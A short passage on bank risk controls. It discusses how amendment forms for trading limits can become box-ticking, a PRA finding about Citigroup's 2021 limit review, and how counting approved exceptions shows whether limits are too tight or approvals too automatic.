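The procedure is less effective at preventing box-ticking, because people can fill in an amendment form as thoughtlessly as any other. Citigroup reviewed many of its other trading limits every year, and the staff responsible had to justify each number. The PRA reports that outside reviewers found the 2021 exercise had missed a wrongly recorded limit. Some controls were missing from the records, and there was not always evidence that the second team had challenged the first team's reasons.

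Counting the exceptions is an easy way to notice this. If a firm approves one or two a year, its limit is probably about right. If it approves several a week, either the limit is too tight or the approvals have become automatic. The gate holder should then examine the exceptions to determine which, and either change the limit openly or start refusing requests.
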